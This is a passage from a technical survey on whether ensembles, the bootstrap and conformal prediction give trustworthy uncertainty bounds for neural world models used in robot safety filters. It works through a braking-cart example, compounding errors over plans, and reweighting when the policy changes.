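Var(c) + Var(e)/M,

so adding members reduces only the second term. The disagreement reflects only the second part too, since c cancels when one member's prediction is subtracted from another's.

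If both parts are normally distributed with mean zero, as Sluijterman and colleagues assume, the t-distribution gives the actual coverage of the nominal 95 per cent interval from a five-member ensemble.

| Variance of the shared error, relative to each member's own error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 18% |

In four simulations based on standard datasets, they estimated this ratio to be between 0.6 and 1, so the shared effect of finite data would lower an ensemble's coverage there by only a few points. The wet patch is worse because every new set of dry trials would lead to roughly the same wrong prediction, so the error does not average out over datasets. Sluijterman and colleagues list such a shared bias as a limitation of their own method and of ensembles in general, and note that it can easily make coverage very low.

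### The bootstrap in linear regression

Because the bootstrap varies the data, it recovers the random part of c for simple models with plenty of data. But El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, showed that it fails even for linear regression when the number of parameters p is a sizeable fraction of the number of samples n.

El Karoui and Purdom studied two versions of the bootstrap. The residual bootstrap fits the model once, keeps the residuals (the gaps between the measurements and the fit), adds randomly drawn residuals back to the fit to create new datasets, and refits. When the model has many parameters, the first fit absorbs some of the noise, so the residuals are too small. Their variance is about σ²(1 − p/n), where σ² is the variance of the real noise, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of measurements. At p/n = 0.5 the intervals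 are therefore about 30 per cent too narrow, which by itself would make a 95 per cent interval miss the true value 17 per cent of the time instead of 5. In simulations with least squares, the intervals missed 10 to 15 per cent of the time at p/n = 0.3 and about 20 per cent at p/n = 0.5, even though the data were ideal for the method, with a correct linear model and independent normal noise.

The pairs bootstrap, which resamples whole data points as the ensembles above do, had the opposite problem, with intervals so wide that they gave almost no information. El Karoui and Purdom propose correcting both versions using assumptions about how the data arose, but they doubt that any resampling method works for every kind of data in this setting.

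Neural world models are far beyond p/n = 0.5 if we crudely count every weight as a parameter. V-JEPA 2's predictor has about 45 weights per frame of robot video. If a network fits its data exactly, its residuals are all zero, so the residual bootstrap gives an interval of width zero.

Penalizing large weights, as most network training does, may not make the bootstrap reliable, even though it reduces the effective number of parameters. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, tested the bootstrap on penalized linear regression. They used an easier standard that required correct coverage only on average over all the parameters, so intervals for some could fail more often if intervals for others failed less. With 200 samples and 20, 100 or 200 parameters, the bootstrap's average coverage was still too low, and the shortfall grew with the number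 of parameters. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, and the bootstrap adds further bias. Bayesian intervals for the same ridge regression had the correct average coverage in a simulation where the spread of the true parameters matched the prior exactly.

### Coverage tests on neural networks

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, trained 40 networks on each of nine regression datasets and took the range of the middle 95 per cent of their predictions. This range contained the measured outcome 39 per cent of the time on a dataset about wine quality and 92 per cent of the time on one about yachts, with an average of 63 per cent over all nine. Intervals from plain linear regression contained it between 90 and 96 per cent of the time on the same datasets. The networks had no variance output, so their range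 left out the noise in the outcomes, and even an ensemble that predicted the true average perfectly would have fallen short of 95 per cent.

Sluijterman and colleagues ran a fairer test. They fitted a random forest to real data, treated it as the true function, and simulated 100 new datasets from it. They could then check how often the interval at each input contained the true value. Each interval came from five networks and was meant to contain the true value 80 per cent of the time. In the simulation based on concrete-strength data, the root-mean-square difference between the actual coverage at each input and 80 per cent was 29 percentage points for the deep ensemble and 57 for the bootstrapped networks. The bootstrapped networks also made larger prediction errors, often by around 20 per cent, because each had seen fewer distinct examples.

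Sluijterman and colleagues' own remedy estimates the variance of c. It repeats the last 30 per cent of each member's training on simulated outcomes and measures how far the predictions move. This reduced the typical miss on the concrete data to 16 points and improved the intervals for the true function in seven of eight simulations. Coverage stayed low at some inputs where the members shared a large bias. A safety check most needs such intervals where training data is scarce, but Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using them to recognize unfamiliar inputs, because "they simply cannot be trusted in regions with little training data".

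Another common method does without an ensemble and trains one network to output a bound directly, for example a value that the outcome should stay below 90 per cent of the time. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that this method, quantile regression, covers too little even when the true bound is linear and the model is linear too. For a nominal level α, the actual coverage is roughly

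α − (α − ½)·d/n,

where d is the number of inputs and n the number of samples. With ten samples per input, a 90 per cent bound covers about 86 per cent. The cause is error in the learned weights, which puts the bound too low in some places and too high in others. For bell-shaped noise, outcomes are denser just below the bound than just above it, so the places where it is too low lose more coverage than the others gain. If the linear model has many more parameters than samples and fits them exactly, coverage falls to about 50 per cent whatever the nominal level. On real data, Bai and colleagues report severe under-coverage for neural networks.

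Ensembles have a better record in image classification, where the uncertain quantity is a label. Kompa and colleagues found that they gave the best combination of coverage and small prediction sets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs. Shifted data reduced the coverage, though. On handwritten digits, the ensemble's prediction sets contained the right digit 99.8 per cent of the time for ordinary test images, and 52 per cent of the time on average for images rotated by 15 to 180 degrees. The average set grew from 1.04 digits to 2.09. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore did rise with the shift, but by too little to keep its coverage. (The test is slightly unfair, since a 6 turned upside down really is a 9.)

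### Cases in which the spread has a clear meaning

The theory of extremely wide networks gives the clearest case. In such a network, which the neural tangent kernel describes, the output depends linearly on the small changes in the weights during training. If a member trains with squared error until it fits noise-free data y at the inputs X, its prediction becomes

fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − gᵢ(X)).

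Here gᵢ is the random function that the network computes before training, and K and k(x) contain similarities under that kernel. Training adds only the correction needed to fit the data. All members therefore agree at the data and differ elsewhere because their initial functions differ.

If the initial functions were draws from a Gaussian process with that kernel, the trained members would be draws from the Gaussian-process posterior, and their spread would estimate the kernel band's σ(x). Ordinary starting weights give the initial functions a somewhat different covariance. Engineers can correct this by adding a suitable random function to each member and keeping it fixed during training.

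Such an addition, called a prior function, can also help networks of ordinary size. Training teaches the rest of the network to cancel the random function where there are data, but does little to cancel it elsewhere. For the cart, prior functions might spread the predictions for the wet patch around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95 per cent interval would then run from 0.41 to 1.59 and just miss the true value of 0.4. A standard deviation of 0.4 would widen the interval enough to include the true value. The engineer has to choose the scale of the prior functions without data from a wet floor, so the scale has the same role as the bound B in the kernel theorem. The wide-network theory also requires B to turn σ(x) into a guaranteed band, and with the neural tangent kernel that band need not narrow as data accumulate.

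Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, obtain formal intervals from networks in a different way. Their problem comes from particle physics. Given samples from two distributions, they estimate the density ratio r(x), which is how many times more probable an observation x is under one distribution than under the other. They train M networks on one dataset, freeze them, and use a second dataset to fit the weights in

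log r(x) = Σ wᵢ·fᵢ(x).

This is again a linear model, with the trained networks fᵢ as its features, and only the few weights wᵢ are now unknown. For a large second dataset, standard theory gives the covariance matrix C of the estimated weights, and the variance of the estimated log r(x) is ΣΣ fᵢ(x)·Cᵢⱼ·fⱼ(x).

Benevedes and Thaler tested ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks on a problem with a known answer, and estimated the share of quark jets in a simulated mixture of particle jets. They report that the intervals have the desired coverage. The proof assumes that some weighting of the networks reproduces the true log ratio exactly, which is again a realizability assumption. They consider this exceptionally unlikely, but argue that the intervals are still valid in practice if the remaining misfit is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. A small misfit is more plausible with larger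 ensembles because they can represent more functions.

The test with a known answer favoured the method, because the true log ratio was a straight line and the test inputs came from the same two distributions as the training data. The method could not correct the five brake networks. Each predicts about 1.0 on both dry and wet concrete, so no weighting of the five gives 1.0 on one and 0.4 on the other.

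### How one-step errors grow along a plan

A plan usually has many steps, and a small error at each step can produce a large error over the whole plan. Two short derivations show how fast this can happen. Both assume that the one-step error is at most ε at every state and action the rollout can reach, which is a stronger guarantee than an ensemble provides.

The first is for random dynamics. Suppose that at each step the model's probability for any event differs from the true probability by at most ε. If the model and the world run side by side from the same state, their random draws can be linked so that whenever they share a state and an action, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The policy picks the same action in both as long as their states match. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the chance that they have separated, and after H steps that chance is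 at most Hε. So the model's probability of a collision during the plan is wrong by at most Hε.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the bound is 1, which is no limit, since any two probabilities differ by at most 1. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps, which lowers the bound to 63 per cent. No general argument can lower it further, because some models reach it. If a model leaves out a 0.1 per cent chance per step of a fatal skid and is otherwise perfect, it predicts no collisions, but the real cart crashes in 63 per cent of its thousand-step runs. Limiting the error to 1 per cent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of 0.00001. In the ten-state world described earlier, where a ten-step plan needed 6.8 million samples of each state-action pair for this accuracy, a thousand-step plan would need 68 billion.

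This bound is no help for deterministic models, because it treats two predictions a millimetre apart as completely different. The second derivation uses distances. Let f be the true dynamics, f̂ the model, and e the distance between the true state s and the predicted state ŝ after some number of steps. Both then follow the same action a. The triangle inequality gives

new distance ≤ ‖f(s, a) − f(ŝ, a)‖ + ‖f(ŝ, a) − f̂(ŝ, a)‖ ≤ L·e + ε,

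where L limits how much one step of the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. Starting from e = 0 and applying this H times gives

ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1 the sum is simply Hε. The table uses ε = 0.001.

| Stretch per step L | Error bound after 10 steps | Error bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
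| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.026 | 45 |

If L is below 1, as for a car whose steering controller keeps returning it to the middle of the lane, old errors die out almost as fast as new ones arise. For a pole balanced on its end, L is above 1 and small errors grow exponentially. The bound is pessimistic, since real dynamics don't stretch errors by the maximum factor at every step and errors can partly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without further information. The table also shows why rollouts like those of Aghabozorgi and colleagues are short, since the bound is still only 0.011 after eight steps with L = 1.1.

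In the second derivation, the model's own error is evaluated at the predicted state ŝ. Once a rollout has drifted away from the recorded data, we therefore need a bound on the error at ŝ, which low error on the data does not provide. People hope that the ensemble members' predictions will differ more as a rollout drifts, so that they can cut the rollout off or discount it. Aghabozorgi and colleagues rely on this when they expect uncertainty to grow along a rollout and later steps to get less weight.

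Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, tested how useful an ensemble's confidence is over longer horizons. Each method used recorded data to predict which of two policies would earn more reward, and gave its confidence in the answer. A good confidence score is low mainly for wrong answers. The tests used four mazes and three simulated walking or running robots, all with low-dimensional states. Some ways of using the ensemble had advantages, but most gave no large, consistent improvement.

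### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement does not track the growing error in latent world models. The paper studied the recurrent state space model, the latent design used in the popular Dreamer family of agents. The model can predict many steps ahead without a new image, and Dreamer learns its policy from these imagined rollouts.

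The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a half-cheetah, a walker and a one-legged hopper move forward. On each task, Berger and colleagues trained agents with two versions of the model, one with continuous latent variables and one with discrete ones. They trained each version from five random seeds, for a million steps per seed, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained an ensemble of five additional networks to predict the next latent state, and used the disagreement among these networks as the measure of uncertainty. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to recover the robot's body position from the latent state, and ran the same actions in the simulator for comparison.

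From each trained agent's rollouts, they took the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They generated ten 50-step rollouts from each state. From familiar starts, the disagreement stayed low and steady while the error in body position kept growing. From unfamiliar starts, the disagreement began high and soon fell to the familiar level, but the error still grew. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. The failure therefore occurs in long predictions made without new images.

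Part of the fall in disagreement may come from how the starting states were selected. States chosen for their extreme disagreement tend to lead to less extreme ones, whatever the model does. This effect can't explain the result from familiar starts, where it would make disagreement rise, so those starts are cleaner evidence that disagreement doesn't track error.

Berger and colleagues attribute the result to an attractor, a region of latent space that rollouts drift towards. In their two-dimensional plots of latent states, rollouts from unfamiliar starts bent towards the paths that the model's states most often follow. Suppose the cart's model starts with the cart on the wet patch and, after a few predicted steps, reaches a latent state that corresponds to normal braking on dry concrete. All five networks have trained on many such states, so their predictions agree. Those predictions are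 correct for dry concrete, but the real cart is still on the wet patch. Disagreement does not reveal this error because it indicates only how well the data determine what follows from a given latent state, not whether the robot is in that state.

The drift also inflated the predicted rewards. Berger and colleagues took 1,000 random starting states for each trained agent and compared the reward predicted along each rollout with the reward that the same actions earned in the simulator. The imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, whereas predictions with a new image at every step were accurate. This is probably because a trained agent spends most of its time doing the task well, so the familiar regions are also the rewarding ones. The error would make a safety check too optimistic. A model that drifts back to normal operation after a slip will predict recoveries that do not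 happen, and the ensemble will not flag the error.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that works directly on the physical state of a simulated half-cheetah, such as joint angles and speeds. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its members disagreed strongly, so an engineer could at least have seen that something was wrong. The comparison uses only one environment, and they chose to show the rollout with the highest average disagreement, which partly guarantees that disagreement looks high. However, they selected the latent rollout by the same rule, and it still settled into a familiar region.

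The paper describes its plots of latent states as "observations rather than definitive findings" and gives no formal account of the attractor. The imperfect decoder may account for some of the measured error, although it worked well as long as new images arrived. The paper's hypothesis is that the failure comes from how these models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix it. The experiments do not cover other latent designs, such as V-JEPA 2. Still, the failure appeared in both versions of the model, so low disagreement is not a general sign that a long latent rollout is accurate.

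### Safety filters built on an ensemble

Ensembles over physical states are the more promising basis for a safety check. Berger and colleagues list several methods that use them to make an agent more cautious, including *Uncertainty-aware predictive safety filters for probabilistic neural network dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026). A predictive safety filter checks an untrusted policy's actions before the machine executes them, much as the gate does in a proof-gated agent. For each proposed action, it searches for a backup plan that could follow the action, keep the machine within its limits, and bring it to a state where a known controller can hold it safely. If the search fails, the filter rejects the action and continues with the backup plan from the previous step.

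When the dynamics have a proven error bound, control theorists can show by induction that such a filter is safe. There is a valid backup plan at the start, and at every later step there is either a new one or the rest of the old one. The rest of the old plan remains valid only if the real machine has stayed within the predicted range. When an ensemble supplies that range, the induction therefore needs the calibrated-model assumption at every step, and no amount of searching for backup plans can establish it. (Held-out data can help to set the width of the range, within limits discussed below.)

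A filter also observes the machine after each step and can plan again, which corrects many small errors but does not always correct a shared bias in time. With the five brake networks, a filter would let the cart come within three metres of the shelf at 2 metres per second, because the networks predict that full braking will stop it within about one metre. On the wet patch, where b is 0.4, the cart is still moving at 1.6 metres per second after one second of full braking, and the shelf is 1.4 metres away. The measured speed is now clear evidence that the model is wrong, but the cart needs another 2.4 metres to stop.

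## Conformal prediction and held-out tests: guarantees tied to one policy

The cart's engineers could have discovered the five networks' shared error by testing them on the wet patch. A test uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it works for a network of any size and needs no theory of how the network learned. But the resulting guarantee is an average over situations like those in the test, and those situations depend on the policy that was acting when the test data were collected.

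### Testing a network on new data

Suppose engineers finish training a network, record n new brakings, and count how often the predicted speed is wrong by more than 0.2 metres per second. Let p be the true rate of such failures and p̂ the rate in the test. If the brakings are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t = √(ln 40/20,000) = 0.0136. So 10,000 samples determine the failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. If the network fails on 3 per cent of the samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true failure rate is 1.6 to 4.4 per cent. The engineers fixed the network before they collected the test data, so the formula doesn't contain the number of weights, and the same test works for a straight line or a video model with 64 billion parameters.

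If the network never fails in 10,000 brakings, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. A network with that failure rate would get through all 10,000 only about 5 per cent of the time.

The samples must be independent. Frames from a single drive are not, because they share a load, a floor and a set of brake pads, so ten thousand frames from ten drives may give little more information than ten independent samples. The samples must also come from the situations where the cart will use the network. If one test braking in a thousand happens on the wet patch, a network that always fails there can still have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, even though a planner may choose that patch nearly every time.

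### Turning errors into prediction sets

In the test above, the engineers chose a tolerance of 0.2 and measured how often the network exceeded it. Split conformal prediction instead fixes the failure rate and finds the tolerance. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the four-step algorithm.

1. Divide the data into a training part and a calibration part with n examples, and train any model on the training part.
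2. Compute the size of the model's error on each calibration example.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. Let q be the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number. If that position is beyond the end of the list, q is infinite.
4. For a new input, predict the interval from q below the model's prediction to q above it.

Suppose the engineers have 19 calibration brakings, with these errors in metres per second:

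0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.24.

For 90 per cent coverage, q is the value at position 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is 0.16. If the network predicts a speed of 1.0 after the next braking, the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.16.

If the new braking is exchangeable with the 19 old ones, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but q will then be large.

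The interval above has the same width everywhere. Engineers can let it vary by dividing each error by the ensemble's disagreement σ(x) before sorting. The quantile q then multiplies σ, as β does in the kernel band, so held-out data can set the width that a safety filter uses. But if all the calibration brakings were on dry concrete, q might be 3. On the wet patch, the five networks disagreed by 0.019 and were wrong by 0.6, so q would have had to be about 32 to cover the error.

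### Prediction sets for whole rollouts

The 90 per cent in the example is also an average over possible calibration sets. About 8 per cent of sets of 19 brakings happen to contain mostly small errors and give a q that covers fewer than 80 per cent of future brakings. The engineers can't know whether theirs is one of them.

Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, replace this average with a PAC guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, their sets miss at most a fraction ε of new outcomes. To achieve this, they choose the smallest sets that miss at most k of the n calibration examples, where k is the largest number for which

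Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ.

The left-hand side is the probability that sets with a true miss rate of ε would miss k or fewer examples. For n = 5,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, k is 22. Sets with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would miss about 50, so a result of 22 or fewer is good evidence that the true rate is lower.

Park and colleagues used these values of n, ε and δ on learned dynamics, with a neural network that predicts the half-cheetah's next state as a normal distribution. Each example was a 20-step rollout, and each prediction set contained sequences of 20 states. They built the sets by chaining the network's mean predictions and adding up its predicted variances. After rescaling the variances on other data, they used the 5,000 rollouts to choose a single number for the overall size. Adding variances does not account for how the dynamics stretch errors from one step to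 the next. This makes the sets larger but does not invalidate the guarantee, because the overall size is chosen from the errors of complete rollouts.

This deals with the problem that errors grow along a plan. The miss rate of 1 per cent applies to all 20 steps together, whereas separate 99 per cent sets for each step would guarantee only 80 per cent for the whole rollout. (Park and colleagues call their sets confidence sets, but they contain outcomes, not candidate dynamics.)

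The guarantee holds for only one policy. Park and colleagues assume the policy is known and fixed, and combine it with the dynamics into a single rule that takes each state to the next. A new policy gives a new rule, which needs new calibration rollouts. A proof-gated agent could not collect them, because it cannot run a new policy without a proof. Park and colleagues leave policy updates to future work.

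### Recalibrating a network's probabilities

Held-out data can also correct the probabilities that a network predicts. Curi and colleagues noted that neural networks generally violate the calibrated-model assumption and pointed to this remedy. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) call a model calibrated if events it gives an 80 per cent probability happen about 80 per cent of the time. After each round of data collection, their agent trains its dynamics model on one part of the data and fits a correction on the rest. For example, if outcomes fall below the model's predicted 90 per cent level only 70 per cent of the time, the correction relabels that level as 70 per cent. On the half-cheetah task, this matched the best earlier result with half as many samples.

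Calibration in this sense is weaker than the calibrated-model assumption. Malik and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated even if it gives the same average probability to every transition. If 5 per cent of all brakings end in a skid, a model that predicts a 5 per cent chance of skidding everywhere is calibrated, even if every skid happens on the wet patch. The calibrated-model assumption requires a correct error bound at the wet patch. Malik and colleagues also claim calibration only in the limit of enough data, whereas conformal prediction's guarantee holds for any number of samples.

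### Coverage at one particular state

A valid prediction set can omit an outcome that matters for safety. Suppose a robot drops a cup in 3 per cent of its attempts. The set containing only "no drop" is correct 97 per cent of the time, so it is a valid 95 per cent prediction set. A planner that used this set as a list of all possible outcomes would treat drops as impossible. A confidence set for the dynamics would contain a rule with a 3 per cent drop rate, which the planner could compare with a limit.

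Prediction sets also keep failing during use. If a robot relies on 95 per cent prediction sets, we should expect about five in every hundred to miss the true outcome, even when the calibration went well. The bounds from a confidence set do not fail in this way if the set contains the true dynamics.

The more serious weakness is that the misses can be concentrated in a few situations. Engineers would like conditional coverage, which holds at each state and action, without having to make assumptions about the dynamics. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) that rules this out. Any method with conditional coverage for every data distribution has prediction sets of infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of repeating exactly, and practically all camera images are such inputs.

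As with the two warehouse floors, the recorded data almost certainly contain nothing from a small enough region around an input x, so they cannot rule out any outcome there, however extreme. The method must therefore include each possible outcome at x with probability at least 1 − α, and adding up these probabilities over all outcomes gives an infinite expected length.

If physics limits the outcomes, the sets are finite but still useless. Suppose full braking can reduce speed by between 0 and 2 metres per second. A 95 per cent set must contain each value in that range with probability at least 0.95, so its average length is at least 1.9 metres per second. Engineers could achieve the same without any data by reporting the whole range 95 per cent of the time and an empty set otherwise.

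Barber and colleagues then ask whether a method can achieve a weaker goal, coverage within every group of situations that makes up at least a fraction δ of the queries. Very wide sets can achieve this. If the sets miss at most a fraction αδ of all queries, they miss at most a fraction α of any such group, even if all the misses fall in it. For 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the queries, the sets must have 99.5 per cent coverage overall. If the groups can be as small as one query in a thousand, the required coverage rises to 99.995 per cent, and split conformal prediction gives infinite intervals unless it has at least 19,999 calibration examples. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions, no method can do substantially better than widening the sets in this way.

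This matters for a safety gate because the actions it approves are one such group. Suppose a gate approves an action only if every outcome in the action's 95 per cent prediction set is safe, and it approves one action in ten. Since 5 per cent of all sets may fail to contain the actual outcome, and those failures could all be among the approved actions, up to half of the approved actions could have outcomes outside their sets.

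Engineers can get coverage within groups if they list the groups beforehand. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, describe several goals of this kind, the simplest being to calibrate separately in each of a fixed number of bins. The cart's engineers could calibrate once on dry concrete and once on wet, and get 95 per cent coverage on each, but only if they knew about the wet patch and had tested the brake there. Lee and Ren's own method takes the miss rate in each small neighbourhood, raises it to a power so that high rates count more, and limits the average. For example, if the root-mean-square miss rate is at most 5 per cent, neighbourhoods where the sets always miss can make up at most 0.25 per cent of the queries, compared with 5 per cent under marginal coverage. A planner could still choose its action from that 0.25 per cent.

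### Reweighting the data for a new policy

When only the policy changes, some of the old calibration data may still be useful. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) shows how to transfer a marginal guarantee from the policy that collected the data to a new one.

Let d(s) be how often a policy visits state s, π(a|s) the probability that it takes action a there, and K(y|s, a) the probability that the outcome is y. K is the dynamics, which a change of policy leaves alone. The old data have distribution P, and the new policy's queries and outcomes have distribution Q:

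P(s, a, y) = d_old(s)·π_old(a|s)·K(y|s, a)
Q(s, a, y) = d_new(s)·π_new(a|s)·K(y|s, a).

Dividing Q by P removes the unknown K:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s)/d_old(s)]·[π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)].

The density ratio measures how much more common each situation will be under the new policy than under the old one. Engineers can calculate it without knowing the dynamics. If both policies act once from the same population of states, the state distributions cancel and the ratio depends only on the action probabilities.

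Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration error by w, then takes the quantile of the weighted errors. Suppose the old policy brakes fully in 20 per cent of cases and gently in the rest, while the new policy brakes fully in 80 per cent. Each recorded case of full braking gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each case of gentle braking gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Of 1,000 recorded cases, about 200 are full braking, and together they have 80 per cent of the total weight.

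Fewer samples now carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative, and here it is 308. The method also includes the new query's own weight, paired with an infinite error, because its outcome is still unknown. With 1,000 brakings, this makes little difference. With ten, of which two are full, a new full braking has 4/14 of the total weight, or 29 per cent. This exceeds 10 per cent, so a 90 per cent prediction set is infinite.

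Engineers who don't know the ratio can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old queries from new ones. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and gives a probability h that a query is new, the estimated ratio is h/(1 − h). It needs only states and actions, and no outcomes. An estimated ratio is exactly right for some distribution Q̂ that differs from Q, and Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage under the new policy is at least

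1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked part of the supporting argument, with the existing theorem on weighted conformal prediction taken as a premise.

### An experiment with 192 robot transitions

To test the method, Mittal and Gupta used a published world model unchanged. The model predicts the features of the next camera image after a Franka robot arm moves. Their data were 192 transitions from 15 recordings of a real arm picking up, pushing and folding objects. Each input contained two camera frames and the arm's movement. The error was the root-mean-square difference between the predicted features and those of the real next frame, so a prediction set is a ball around the predicted features.

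They ranked the 192 transitions by how far the arm moved, then drew samples that favoured small movements for calibration and large ones for testing, rather than running a second policy on the robot. λ sets the strength of this shift. At λ = 1.5, the transition with the largest movement is about 20 times as likely to be drawn for testing as for calibration, and the reverse is true of the one with the smallest. Larger movements were harder to predict (the correlation between movement rank and error was 0.80), so the shift made the test harder.

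For each strength, they drew 500 calibration samples and 10,000 test samples, and repeated the procedure 50 times. The table gives average results for prediction sets with 90 per cent nominal coverage.

| Shift λ | Total variation between old and new distributions | Coverage, ordinary conformal | Coverage, learned weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
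| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The world model and the robot's dynamics were the same in every row. At the strongest shift, sets meant to cover 90 per cent of outcomes missed nearly half of them, because the calibration errors came mostly from small movements. The learned weights restored coverage by increasing the average radius from 0.94 to 1.28. Weights from the exact ratio gave almost the same coverage, 91.0 per cent.

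Engineers often cap large weights to raise the effective sample size. A cap of 5 raised it from 73 to 125 at the strongest shift, but coverage fell to 83.8 per cent. The capped weights correspond to a distribution with fewer large movements than the test contained.

The experiment shows clearly that a change of policy can invalidate a prediction set while the model stays the same. It is weaker evidence that learned weights will work on a real robot. The calibration and test samples were both drawn with replacement from the same 192 transitions, so the test contained no new robot movements. The classifier's task was also unusually easy, because its only input was the movement's rank and the logarithm of the true ratio was exactly linear in that rank. Its weights were within 0.9 per cent of the true distribution in total variation, which guarantees 89.1 per cent coverage. Mittal and Gupta computed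 that distance from the exact distributions, which engineers working on a real robot would not have. A bound based on the classifier's excess prediction error guaranteed only 66.5 per cent coverage, and they computed that error from the exact distributions too.

### Where reweighting stops

Mittal and Gupta limit their guarantee to one-step predictions, marginal coverage, unchanged dynamics, and new policies that stay within the situations the old policy could reach. The last condition is the hardest for a planner to meet. If the old policy never braked on the wet patch but the planner does, the ratio there is infinite and there is no recorded error to reweight. When actions are continuous, a planner that computes one exact action for each state also violates the condition, because the old policy had zero probability of choosing that exact action. Engineers can restore the ratio in that case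 by making the planner choose at random from a small range around its preferred action.

Recorded actions get large weights when the new policy acts only within a small range. In the 20-dimensional example, the ReLU unit's output was non-zero only in a cap containing 1.4 in 100 million of the possible actions. If the old data covered all directions evenly and the new policy acted only inside that cap, each recorded action in the cap would get a weight of about 71 million.

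Long plans have a similar problem, because the ratio for a sequence of actions is the product of the ratios at each step. For the policy that brakes fully four times as often as the old one, a sequence of 20 full brakings has a weight of 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. One-step predictions avoid the product but still need the state ratio d_new/d_old. To estimate it, the classifier needs examples of states the new policy visits. The agent can get these only by running the policy, which the gate blocks, or by predicting them with the model whose accuracy is in question.

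*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by limiting the new policy from the start. It begins with a policy known to be safe and a more ambitious, untested one. The agent may use the ambitious policy only as long as no action becomes more than β times as likely as under the safe policy. If β is 2 and the safe policy causes damage in 1 per cent of cases, the new policy can cause damage in at most 2 per cent. The method uses data from the safe policy to choose β, starting with cautious values. It keeps the average loss below a limit the user sets, provided the losses and the choice of β are sufficiently stable.

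Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, choosing informative measurements, and designing biological molecules. They also explain that ordinary prediction sets are not enough for choosing a policy, because the usual guarantees hold for a policy fixed in advance. Using the sets to select the policy makes it depend on the calibration data, which voids the guarantee. The same thing happens when an agent searches through many plans. Their own guarantee still concerns a policy's average loss. The agent also cannot try an action that the safe policy never takes, because β times a probability of zero is zero.

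### Conformal prediction inside latent models

Researchers have added conformal prediction to safety filters that plan in a latent space. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) begins with a simulated car that must avoid two areas. For one of these areas, the training images never showed the car entering it. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, the car in the prediction suddenly jumped to a safe place, so an ordinary filter would have classified the drive as safe.

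Their filter uses an ensemble to measure how unfamiliar each predicted transition is, and treats any transition that scores above a threshold as a failure to avoid. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using held-out transitions from the training distribution. This guarantees that the filter accepts a familiar transition with at least the stated probability. The guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not bound how often the filter accepts an unfamiliar transition, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on. The five brake networks differed by only 0.019 on the wet patch, so with any threshold above that, the filter would accept the plan. Seo and colleagues report that the filter prevented failures in simulation and with a real Franka arm, including in a game of Jenga, where the data lacked most of the ways the tower could fall.

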